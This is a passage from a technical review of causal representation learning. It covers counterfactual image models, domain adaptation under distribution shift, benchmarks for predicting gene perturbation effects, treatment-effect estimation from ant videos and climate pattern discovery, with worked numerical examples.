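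Neural networks also performed poorly. One predicted the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from a curve of air pressure over time, but it failed when a change to a barometer's sampling setting altered the curves very slightly.

Predicting a target only from its causes doesn't help if it has none. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) predict whether the green light is at a low, medium or high level. The experimenter sets this light directly, so no other variable in the tunnel causes it, and the training and test environments use different ranges of brightness. The probability of each light level given the sensor readings therefore changes between environments, but the light's effect on the sensors stays the same.

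Their method uses this stable part. Suppose there are only two levels, and a sensor reads 10 on average when green is low and 30 when it is high. If the average reading in a new environment is 25, the share p of high settings must satisfy

10(1 − p) + 30p = 25

which gives p = 0.75 without any labels from the new environment. The actual method does this calculation for each combination of the other variables it uses. With three levels it needs two stable effects of the target, or an additional assumption about the form of the probabilities.

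Goddard and Xiang trained on two of the three environments and tested on the third, using 750 samples from each. Ordinary logistic regression and neural networks averaged at most about 50% accuracy when tested on the low or high environment, and about 25% on the medium one. The neural-network version of their method beat these baselines in all three cases. It also beat two methods that require the whole prediction rule to stay the same, which is the wrong requirement when the target's own mechanism changes. However, the method needs unlabeled sensor readings from the new environment, so it can adapt to a change only after it happens.

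### Whether invariance helps with few labels

In practice, people often have a few labeled examples from the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies whether causal knowledge still helps linear regression in this situation. The method trains several candidate models on plentiful old data, each using a different subset of the features, and uses the new examples to choose among them. If none of the candidates fits the new data well enough, it uses a model trained only on the new examples.

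In their main example, Y has two causes and two effects, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, both causes and one effect shift by an amount t, while the other effect keeps its old mechanism. With unlimited old data, the mean squared errors are:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and the stable effect | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
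| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.33 |

The model with all four features is best until t reaches about 1.22. After that, the model with the causes and the stable effect is better. The causes-only model is never the best of the three, even though its error is as stable as the second model's, because it omits the stable effect, which is useful for prediction.

The number of new examples needed to choose between two models depends on the gap Δ between their errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that a number proportional to 1/Δ is enough, provided it also exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. With fewer than a constant times 1/Δ, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error on the order of Δ. At t = 3, the gap between the last two columns is 0.83, so 1/Δ is 1.2. At t = 1.5, the gap is 0.083, and the choice takes about ten times as many examples. Causal knowledge is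 therefore most useful after large shifts and harder to exploit after small ones, although choosing the wrong model after a small shift also adds less error.

Their simulations showed the same pattern. With four new examples, the method did worse than the stable model at medium shifts, especially when it had many candidates. With eight, its error was much closer to the stable model's. At large shifts, four examples were enough even when the method considered every possible subset of features and had no causal knowledge to narrow them down.

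Kostin and colleagues then applied the method to light-tunnel sensor readings, using three environments for training and a fourth as the new setting. They report that their real-data experiments support the theory. They also extended the approach to light-tunnel images, where the candidates are linear probes. These are simple predictors trained on the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. The probes can be compared by how well they predict in the new setting, without first determining whether any CLIP feature corresponds to a color or a polarizer angle.

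## Counterfactual images from deep structural causal models

Hospitals usually store a scan with the patient's age, sex and diagnosis and the type of scanner, so some of the variables CRL tries to discover are already on record. A *deep structural causal model* takes such variables and their causal graph as given, treats the image as one more variable that they cause, and uses neural networks to learn only the mechanisms. Its main use is to generate counterfactual images, such as the X-ray a different scanner would have produced of the same patient.

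*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) takes the causal graph as given. It assumes that the graph is correct, that no common causes are hidden and that the data contain a value for every variable. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to the newest scanner and does not record how sick they are. Severity is then a hidden common cause of which scanner is used and what the scan shows, so a model trained on these scans may add signs of illness when asked to change only the scanner.

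### Inferring the noise behind an image

Pawlowski and colleagues follow the same three steps as the toy-car calculation in the opening section. They infer the noise behind the observed image (*abduction*), replace the mechanism of the variable they want to change (*action*), and run the modified model forward with the same noise (*prediction*).

Their first test uses Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with adjustable strokes. They made the stroke thickness t affect the brightness i:

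t := 0.5 + noise

i := 191·σ(0.5·ε + 2t − 5) + 64

Here ε is standard normal noise, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a digit has the average thickness, 2.5, and a brightness of 182.9. How bright would it have been with a thickness of 2?

For abduction, we solve the second equation for the noise. Here (182.9 − 64)/191 is 0.6225, which equals σ(0.5). Since 2t − 5 is 0, this gives 0.5·ε = 0.5, so ε = 1. For the action, we set t to 2. The predicted brightness is then 191·σ(0.5 + 4 − 5) + 64, or about 136. A typical digit of that thickness, with ε = 0, has a brightness of about 115. The counterfactual digit is brighter than that because the original was bright for its thickness.

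With real data the equations are unknown, so the model has to learn mechanisms that it can run backwards. Each noise term directly affects only one variable, so abduction can handle one mechanism at a time. For single numbers such as thickness and brightness, Pawlowski and colleagues use *normalizing flows*, networks made entirely of invertible steps. A flow turns simple noise ε into data x, and the density of x is the density of ε divided by the factor by which the flow stretches space at that point. Training can therefore maximize the exact likelihood, and running the flow backwards gives the exact noise.

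Flows are expensive for images because every intermediate step has as many dimensions as the image itself. Pawlowski and colleagues use a variational autoencoder instead and split the noise into two parts. The encoder estimates a short code for high-level features, such as the style of the handwriting. The decoder predicts every pixel from this code and the attributes, and whatever it gets wrong counts as low-level noise. If both parts stay fixed, and the pixel noise has constant variance, the counterfactual is

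new pixel = old pixel + (prediction with new attributes − prediction with old attributes)

If a pixel has a value of 200, and the decoder predicts 190 with the old attributes and 140 with the new ones, its counterfactual value is 150. The original prediction error of 10 is added to the new prediction, so the counterfactual image keeps fine detail even when the decoder's own images are blurry.

The equations behind Morpho-MNIST are known, so its true counterfactuals are available. When Pawlowski and colleagues increased digit thickness by 2, the average pixel error was 17.6 for the full causal model and 41.6 for a model that treated the image as independent of thickness and brightness. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness thickened the digits but did not brighten them, and its error was 31.8. Yet this model reconstructed unaltered images slightly better than the full model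 (4.26 against 4.43), so reconstruction error would have been a poor guide to counterfactual accuracy.

They also modeled brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain) as the other variables. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain but left the pattern of folds unchanged. These changes are plausible, but no true counterfactuals exist to check them against. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate counterfactual for age.

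### Scores that need no correct answer

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, propose checking three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model:

- *Composition*: changing nothing returns the original image.
- *Reversibility*: changing an attribute and then changing it back returns the original image. This applies only if the mechanism is invertible.
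- *Effectiveness*: after a change, the image shows the new value. A separate predictor, usually another network, reads the value from the image.

They tested several models on colored digits, including two that are useless by design. Distances are between pixels, so lower is better:

| Model | Distance after changing nothing | Distance after changing the digit and back | Correct digit after a change |
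|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Draws a new image without using the input | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| Generative adversarial network | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

A model that returns its input unchanged gets two of the three scores perfect. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore concludes that the scores cannot show which model is best unless one model wins on all three.

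Repeating a test can reveal damage that builds up slowly. After ten rounds with no changes requested, the autoencoder's distance from the original image had grown from 6.0 to 17.4, close to the 19.0 of a model that never used the input.

Monteiro and colleagues also tested the effect of correlated attributes in the training data. When color was independent of the digit, changing the digit shifted the color by about 1.3% of the color scale. When each digit had its own narrow range of colors, the shift rose to 10.7%. Resampling the training images to make digit and color independent reduced the shift only to 6.4%, because some combinations never occurred. When 1% of the images had random colors, the same resampling reduced it to 2.3%. Data from a hospital whose scanners serve entirely different groups of patients would lack images that break the correlation.

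With faces, the more the model copied from the original photograph, the harder the image was to change. The model had 42 groups of latent variables, and Monteiro and colleagues could choose how many to infer from the photograph. With all 42, the image's distance from the original was only 3.7 when no attribute was changed, but the F1 score for "smiling" after a change was 0.85 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). With only 8, F1 improved to 0.93, but the distance grew to 20.9.

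### Sharper images and better control

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the low-resolution autoencoders of 2020 with hierarchical variational autoencoders, which have many layers of latent variables and can represent both overall shape and fine texture. On Morpho-MNIST, the share of images that showed the requested digit rose from 83.2% to 99.5%, and the brightness error after a change of thickness fell from 8.3 to 1.8. With a different training penalty, the older model reached 97.9% on digits, but its brightness error rose to 14.1.

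When given new attributes, these more powerful models often returned the original image nearly unchanged. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training. They generated counterfactuals with random attributes, used predictors to estimate the attributes of the resulting images, and adjusted the image model until the estimates matched the requested values. A constraint kept the model's fit to real images from getting worse.

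On brain scans of 192 × 192 pixels, this reduced the error in brain volume after a requested change from about 64 ml to 25 ml. On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the AUC for predicting disease after a requested change in disease status rose from 0.72 to 0.98. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) These gains are somewhat inflated, because the second stage trains the model using the same predictors that measure effectiveness. The predictor's AUC on real X-rays was only 0.94, which suggests that the generated images exaggerate the signs of disease.

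Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared the main types of model on digits, brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and photographs of celebrities:

| Test | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: distance after changing nothing | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Digits: correct digit after changing it | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
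| Brain scans: distance after changing nothing | 18.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Faces: F1 for age after changing it | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Faces: F1 for beard after changing it | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The hierarchical model was best in every row, but the results for faces are poor in absolute terms. The face model in these rows has four attributes that affect one another, such as age and baldness. Melistas and colleagues blame the low baldness scores on the scarcity of bald people in the data. They also found that the hierarchical model failed on faces of 256 × 256 pixels, possibly because the second stage of training works less well as images get larger.

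*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies the same procedure of inverting and regenerating to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. At the time, diffusion models had handled only graphs in which a single attribute affects the image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) takes a closely related approach, using a continuous flow that moves noise gradually towards an image. Running the flow backwards with the old attributes infers the noise, and running it forwards with the new ones gives the counterfactual.

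They compared it with the 2023 model on chest X-rays. The table shows how far the predictors' performance on counterfactuals was from their performance on real images:

| Attribute changed and then read | 2023 hierarchical model | 2025 flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC points) | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Race (AUC points) | 8.64 | 0.05 |
| Disease (AUC points) | 3.79 | 2.28 |
| Age (years of error) | 0.45 | 0.84 |

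The flow's scores are easier to trust because it needed no second stage of training against predictors, but it was worse on age whichever attribute was changed. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adapts large pretrained image models into mechanisms, whereas most earlier methods train from scratch on the target images.

### When the data allow several counterfactuals

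Good scores do not show that a counterfactual is correct. Suppose two scanners, A = 0 and A = 1, record the brightness X of a patient's lungs, and U is standard normal noise that stands for the patient's anatomy. In one model,

X := A + U

In another, the noise has the opposite effect on the second scanner:

X := U if A = 0, and X := 1 − U if A = 1

Because −U has the same distribution as U, both models predict a normal distribution with variance 1 on each scanner, with mean 0 on the first and mean 1 on the second. They also make the same predictions if a hospital assigns patients to scanners at random. But for a patient with X = 2 on the first scanner, one model predicts 3 on the second scanner and the other predicts −1.

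The two models also get the same scores. Both return the original image when nothing changes or when a change is undone, and both produce the right distribution of images for the new scanner. The three properties guarantee that a function gives the counterfactuals of some causal model, but not necessarily the true one.

Images have far more noise dimensions than this example, so models of them have more room to disagree. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a general method for constructing rival models when the noise has several dimensions. For example, rotating Gaussian noise by a different angle for each scanner does not change the distribution of images. The same freedom made nonlinear ICA unsolvable from passive data. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker object that earlier deep structural causal models, including those of 2020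 and 2023, cannot rule out such rivals and so cannot support causal claims.

Monteiro and colleagues offer a pragmatic reply. They accept that the true model is generally out of reach but argue that one can still reject models that violate the three properties. This helps identify bad models, but it does not help choose between the two scanner models.

Another reply is to assume that brightness increases with U on both scanners, which leaves only the first scanner model. Each patient then keeps their brightness rank, so someone at the 98th percentile on one scanner is also at the 98th on the other. For mechanisms with one-dimensional noise and no hidden common causes, it is enough to assume that the mechanism strictly increases with the noise to identify counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) used such assumptions but left open how to extend them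 to several dimensions.

The 2025 flow paper extends them using *optimal transport*, the problem of finding the map that turns one distribution into another while moving points the smallest average squared distance. Under regularity conditions, exactly one such map takes the noise to the images for each setting of the attributes. If the true mechanisms are these maps and the noise has the assumed distribution, the counterfactuals are unique.

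De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also claim that the resulting map from real to counterfactual images preserves order, meaning that the difference between two images before the change has a positive inner product with their difference after it. This doesn't hold in general. For example, suppose the mechanism is [2, 1; 1, 1]·U on one scanner and [1, 0; 0, 9]·U on the other, both optimal transport maps. Two patients who differ by (5, 1) on the first scanner then differ by (4, −27) on the second, and the inner product is 20 − 27 = −7. The counterfactuals are still unique, but the appeal to preserved ranks is weaker for images than for single numbers.

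One test of the method uses ellipses with known counterfactuals. The model sees one point on an ellipse and its angle, and has to predict the points at all other angles. An earlier flow had an average error of 607%, and the optimal-transport flow had an error of 0.76%. The paper's ordinary flow, without optimal transport, had an error of 2.3%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the property that the theorem requires.

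A more cautious option is to report a range. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes what remains undetermined for yes-or-no variables. Each person follows one of four rules: the outcome is always no, always yes, the same as the cause, or its opposite. Suppose a randomized trial finds that 30% of patients recover without a drug and 60% with it. The share of people who recover only with the drug can then be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Dividing by the 70% who do not recover untreated gives a probability between 43% and 86% that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the probability is 43%. The uncertainty maps that accompany some counterfactual scans reflect uncertainty about the noise within a single model, so they do not show this kind of range.

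Researchers can sometimes test whether order is preserved. For example, scanning the same people on both machines would distinguish the two scanner models, but no similar test exists for a change of sex or race.

### Training on counterfactual images

Useful training images may matter more for robustness than exact counterfactuals. *Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference* (Wang et al., 2021) applied a deep structural causal model to brain measurements from several sites to estimate what the measurements would have been if every scan had come from the same site. More recent work generates extra images and trains another model on them.

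*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) uses the 2023 hierarchical model to produce counterfactual images. The two versions of an image in contrastive learning usually differ in cropping or color, but here the second version can show the same patient as if scanned on a different machine. According to the theory of paired views, a good encoder should discard information about the scanner and keep what the two versions share.

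*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that this method outperformed SimCLR and DINO-v2, two standard ways of training encoders, on images from different scanners. The advantage was largest for scanners with few training images and for tasks with few labels. The review also reports smaller differences in performance between patient groups. These results are direct evidence of better robustness, but only to one known source of variation that the researchers chose in advance. *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) extends the approach to marking regions in chest X-rays. It generates versions of an X-ray that change the scanner, the presence of fluid around the lungs, or both.

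Non-identifiability affects these uses differently. If one only adds the generated images to a training set with their labels, both scanner models above are equally good, because they produce the same distribution of images for each scanner. Contrastive learning also depends on how the images are paired. The second scanner model would pair an image in which a patient's lungs look bright with one in which they look dark, and the encoder would learn to discard a real feature of the patient.

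*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) studies the simpler use, adding images to a training set for chest X-rays. Counterfactuals tended to help more than images generated from scratch. The paper attributes this to slightly better image quality, since a counterfactual only modifies an existing labeled image. Both the "Causal" and "Undirected" approaches improved on simpler ways of conditioning the generator on attributes. Since the undirected approach also helped, some of the gain probably comes from realistic variation in the training images rather than from knowing which variable causes which.

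## Results on single-cell, ecological and climate data

A biologist can perturb thousands of genes in one experiment and measure the result in each cell. Single-cell biology therefore has the labelled interventions that most image collections lack, but it has no record of the latent variables.

On data like these, a method can succeed by predicting measurements under new conditions, by estimating a treatment's effect correctly, or by recovering latent variables that someone has checked independently. A method can do the first two even with the wrong latent variables, and both are much easier to test than the third.

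### Gene perturbations as interventions

In a perturbation screen, each cell receives a guide RNA that directs a CRISPR protein to a chosen gene, and the protein disables the gene or changes its activity. Single-cell RNA sequencing then counts the transcripts of thousands of genes in each cell and identifies the cell's guide from a barcode. Cells with the same guide form one environment with a known label, and untreated cells provide the undisturbed distribution.

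The latent variables of interest are *gene programs*, groups of genes that act together in a process such as cell division. The label identifies the perturbed gene but not the programs affected, so it is unknown which latent variables the perturbation targets.

The counts are also very noisy. Suppose a gene accounts for 0.05% of a cell's transcripts and the instrument captures 4,000 transcripts from that cell. The expected count is 2, but under a typical noise model (a negative binomial with variance 6), a third of identical cells would have a count of 0. If the instrument captured 8,000 transcripts instead, the expected count would double with no change in the biology. Most identifiability proofs assume noiseless mixing, so their assumptions don't hold for these counts.

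A guide may also act on unintended genes or fail to act on the intended one. Even a precise perturbation can have broad side effects. In the human cell line RPE1, many perturbations destabilize the chromosomes, and the cells tend to stop dividing in response, whichever gene the guide targeted. A perturbation label therefore does not guarantee an intervention on a single latent variable.

Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. They can only compare a population of perturbed cells with a population of untreated ones. Nobody knows how many gene programs there are, so researchers also have to choose the number of latent variables themselves.

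### Sparse shifts in gene programs

*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska et al., 2022) applies the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to such screens. Its model, sVAE+, is a variational autoencoder with a switch for every combination of perturbation and latent variable. The perturbation shifts the variable's mean if the switch is on; otherwise the variable keeps a standard normal distribution. With 100 perturbations, the prior probability that a given switch is on is only 1/101. The decoder outputs each gene's share of the transcripts, and a negative binomial distribution accounts for the noise and the number of transcripts captured. Training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the counts, including the prior on the switches.

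The preference for few switches separates the variables, as sparse dynamics do in time series, because a rotated description would need more switches. However, the model has no arrows between latent variables, so if one program activates another, both appear as direct targets of the perturbation. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that this matters in practice, because many experiments measure cells hours or days after the perturbation, when feedback has had time to spread.

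In simulations with 15 latent variables, an ordinary autoencoder had an MCC of 0.46, and an earlier sparse model, sVAE, had 0.72. sVAE+ scored higher still, but it was less successful at finding which perturbations target which variables, with an F1 score of about 0.5.

Lopez and colleagues took their real data from a 2019 screen by Norman and co-authors, in which CRISPR raised the activity of one or two genes at a time in leukemia cells. They kept about 105,000 cells and held out the 30 perturbations with the strongest effects. For each of these, they froze the decoder, fitted new means for the latent variables to the held-out cells, and computed the likelihood of those cells. The test measures how well the existing latent variables can describe a new perturbation, not whether the model could have predicted its effect.

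| Method | Simulated cells | Real cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 327.1 | 776.3 |
| β-VAE (encourages independent factors) | 392.7 | 777.2 |
| Identifiable autoencoder | 323.3 | 777.9 |
| sVAE | 318.3 | 776.0 |
| sVAE+ | 315.4 | 775.3 |

The numbers are negative log-likelihoods for held-out perturbations, so lower is better. On real cells, sVAE+ beat the ordinary autoencoder by 0.9, or about 0.1%. The gap is small but real, since it is several times larger than the variation between training runs. The identifiable autoencoder, which uses perturbation labels without the sparsity assumption, did worse than the ordinary one.

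A second test used 683 perturbations from a much larger screen by Replogle and co-authors. Lopez and colleagues held out all the perturbations in one biological pathway at a time, for eight pathways, and sVAE+ had the best likelihood in most cases. This is modest evidence that sparsity helps with unfamiliar perturbations. The other models tested were also autoencoders, so the test doesn't show whether a simpler model would have done as well.

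### Predicting pairs of perturbations

The 105 genes in one version of the Norman dataset form 5,460 possible pairs, but the experiment covered only 112 of them. A model that could predict the effect of a pair from its two genes would save much laboratory work. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires et al., 2023) proves that such prediction is possible in principle, even when interventions are imperfect and the learner cannot separate a variable from its causes.

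The tabletop scene shows why separation is unnecessary here. Suppose a learner outputs S = D + B instead of the car's distance D. Weakening the motor changes D := 3B + U2 to D := 2B + U2, so in the learner's variables S := 4B + U2 becomes S := 3B + U2. A dimmer lamp lowers the average of B by 1. For both changes together, the learner predicts that S falls by 3 on average. Its decoder computes the car's distance as S − B, which puts the car 2 units closer than usual, and the true equations give the same answer. A correct prediction for a pair of changes is therefore no evidence that the learner has found the true variables.

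Their model, the discrepancy autoencoder, handles the lack of paired cells by inventing the missing half of each pair:

1. An encoder estimates the noise values behind an untreated cell.
2. A second network assigns the perturbation's label to one latent variable and chooses the size of a shift.
3. The structural equations and the decoder turn the noise and the shift into a "virtual" perturbed cell.
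4. Training compares the population of virtual cells with the real perturbed cells.

The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is based on a similarity score k that falls with the distance between two cells:

MMD² = average k(virtual, virtual) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(virtual, real)

The MMD is zero when the two populations have the same distribution. The rest of the objective rewards good reconstruction of untreated cells, keeps the noise close to a standard normal distribution, and penalizes arrows in the causal graph. The model predicts a pair by applying both shifts at once.

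Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 8,907 untreated cells and the cells with a single perturbed gene, and held out all 112 pairs of perturbed genes. The predicted average expression for the pairs had an R² of 0.98 across 5,000 genes and 0.88 across the 20 genes that changed most in each case. The model predicted the joint effect of ETS2 and CEBPE well, but its predictions were badly wrong for some other pairs, such as ETS2 and DUSP9.

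An R² of 0.98 sounds better than it is, because some genes are always far more active than others. Suppose normal activity varies across genes with a variance of 1, and a perturbation adds unrelated changes with a variance of 0.02. A model that predicts no change at all then has an R² of 1/1.02, which is also 0.98. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their model with such a baseline or with other published methods, but they did remove parts of it:

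| Version | MMD, single genes | MMD, pairs | R², single genes | R², pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| Without the causal layer | 0.348 | 0.427 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Without the discrepancy term | 2.966 | 3.358 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

Removing the discrepancy term made the generated populations far less realistic, as measured by MMD, but barely affected R², which compares only averages. If half the cells respond strongly and half not at all, a model in which every cell responds moderately can match the average perfectly.

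The causal layer helped slightly with single genes and made no clear difference for pairs, which were the test of generalization. One likely reason is that the structural equations in this implementation are linear. A neural decoder can absorb a linear layer, so the causal layer makes the model easier to interpret but doesn't let it represent anything new.

### The additive baseline

The simplest way to predict the effect of perturbing two genes together is to add their separate effects, which requires no training. If a gene's log expression is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing gene A and 5.5 after perturbing gene B, the additive prediction for perturbing both is 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5.

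Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared this rule with seven deep learning models on the Norman data. Five were *foundation models* pretrained on large collections of single-cell data (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE). The last three of these were not designed to predict perturbations and needed an added linear decoder. The other two models were GEARS, which uses a network of known relations between genes, and CPA, an autoencoder that represents perturbations in its latent space. The models trained on all 100 single-gene perturbations and half of the 124 pairs, then predicted the other half. In five random splits, every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which used no data on pairs.

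None of the deep models found interactions between genes better than a baseline that always predicts no change. One would expect them to have an advantage here, because additive predictions are wrong by definition when two genes interact. In the example above, an observed value of 6.1 would be a *buffering* interaction, because the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and 7 would be *synergistic*. About 4% of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene showed a detectable interaction. The baseline can detect some buffering, because it predicts a smaller change than the additive model wherever the separate effects are large. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering and were rarely right about synergy.

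The benchmark included neither sVAE+ nor the discrepancy autoencoder, so this result doesn't refute CRL. CPA is the most similar model it tested, but Lopez and colleagues point out that CPA has no identifiability guarantee. The result still raises the standard of evidence. The discrepancy autoencoder also adds the effects of two perturbations, but it does so in its latent space, before a nonlinear decoder. We don't yet know whether this works better than adding log expression directly, because Zhang and colleagues used different genes and scores on the same screen.

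### Genes that nobody has perturbed

Predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in training is a different problem from predicting the effect of a new combination of familiar perturbations. Yao and colleagues make a similar distinction for interventions on latent variables. Several CRL methods can handle new combinations of familiar interventions, but the effect of intervening on a latent variable that no training intervention targeted is impossible to predict without further assumptions.

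The framework of Yi and colleagues also applies here, since it requires some structure that relates new perturbations to old ones. Without that structure, a gene that nobody has perturbed could have any effect, even on a program the model already represents, so the prediction has to come from some other source of information about the gene.

GEARS takes this information from Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, and foundation models are supposed to learn it from their large collections of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested both ideas against two simple baselines on three further datasets. One baseline always predicts the average over the training perturbations. The other describes each measured gene and each perturbed gene by a short list of numbers, collected in matrices G and P, and fits

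expression ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + average

where W is the only matrix that the fitting step estimates. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

The same linear model, with the perturbation matrix P computed from a separate perturbation screen, consistently beat all the other approaches. Using gene descriptions from the foundation models instead gave little benefit over descriptions computed from the training data. This fits the theoretical point that interventions contain information that passive data lack. However, the model did not try to find separate causal variables. It used ten principal components, which are mixtures chosen only to explain the most variance.

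### The dispute over metrics

Earlier papers had reported much better results for deep models. For example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its single-gene predictions with those of CPA, a no-change baseline, and a model that spreads effects through an inferred gene network. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some of these comparisons were too easy. CPA was not designed for unseen genes, and the linear model in the scGPT paper seems to have defaulted to predicting no change for those genes. They also asked the developers of the seven models to review the benchmark code. The CPA team submitted a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published comparison uses the original code.

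*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) explains why an average can be hard to beat. In many screens, most perturbations push cells in a similar direction, because the experimenters chose related genes or because cells have a general response to damage. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Suppose the effect of each perturbation is a common shift with a variance of 4 across genes plus a specific part with a variance of 1. A model that predicts only the common shift then has a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89, with the true effect, although it predicts the same effect for every perturbation.

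Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. For single unseen genes, the average over training perturbations had the highest correlation in all ten. When they scored only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT did better than this average on three related datasets from one source, in which perturbations had more varied effects. They propose scores that remove the shift common to the perturbations. On these scores, some methods partly recover the effects of groups of genes with related functions, but unseen perturbations remain much harder to predict than it appears from the usual scores.

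Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple baseline outperforms the leading deep models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* makes a comparable claim for a different task, predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question undecided, citing newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better. It recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. Someone looking for synergistic drug targets needs to find rare interactions, and a low average error helps little with that.

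### Estimating a treatment effect from ant videos

Cadei and co-authors filmed groups of three ants to find out whether exposure to a chemical changes how often they groom each other. Labelling every frame by hand is slow, so they planned to label some videos, train a classifier to recognize grooming, and estimate the effect from its predictions on the rest. They found that neither multi-view nor interventional CRL methods applied directly, because the experiment did not meet the methods' assumptions.

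An accurate classifier can still give a biased estimate of a treatment effect. Suppose treated ants groom in 30% of frames and untreated ants in 20%, a true effect of 10 percentage points. A classifier that overestimates grooming by 5 points in both groups still gives the correct effect. A classifier that is perfect on treated ants but overestimates grooming by 10 points in untreated ants gives an estimated effect of zero. Its bias is as large as the true effect, a *treatment effect relative bias* of 100%.

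Yao and colleagues therefore wanted a classifier whose errors do not depend on the video. They used VREx, an existing method that adds a penalty to the total error:

total error over videos + λ × variance of the error between videos

Suppose one classifier has errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two videos, and another has an error of 0.32 on both. With λ = 0, which is ordinary training, the first scores better because its total error is 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the second. With λ = 100, the variance of the first classifier's errors (0.04) adds 4 to its score, so the second scores much better.

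They varied λ from 0 to 10,000, with 20 training runs for each value, and labelled only a minority of the data. They left out whole videos in one design and certain positions in the recording setup in the other. When they left out whole videos, the average relative bias fell from 100% with ordinary training to 20% with λ = 100. Accuracy also improved at first, then declined when the penalty became too strong.

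In practice, researchers would have to choose λ without knowing the true effect. Yao and colleagues estimated the bias on a small, varied validation set and found the estimate a reasonable but imperfect guide to choosing λ. For the design that left out positions, choosing by ordinary prediction error worked slightly better.

A fivefold reduction in bias on real data is one of the more useful results in this literature, and it can be checked against the full annotations. It doesn't show that VREx recovered latent variables, though. VREx comes from research on generalizing to new domains, and it is linked to CRL by the argument that both are meant to find something that stays the same across environments. Nobody tested whether the classifier's features correspond to separate causes of grooming, and the effect estimate doesn't require them to. The same method did worse than guessing on Colored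 MNIST.

### Regions and remote connections in the climate

Climate scientists want to know how large patterns such as El Niño affect weather in distant places, but their instruments and simulators record values at thousands of grid points. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard et al., 2024) presents a method that learns the patterns, as latent variables, and the connections between them over time. Nobody can intervene on El Niño, so instead of interventions the method relies on the assumption that each grid point depends on only one latent variable.

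Suppose Z1 determines the pressure at two grid points in the Pacific, and Z2 determines it at two in the Atlantic. An alternative description using Z1 + Z2 and Z1 − Z2 contains the same information, but each grid point then depends on both variables, which violates the assumption. The learned variables therefore correspond to regions of the map. The assumption fails if two patterns directly affect the same place.

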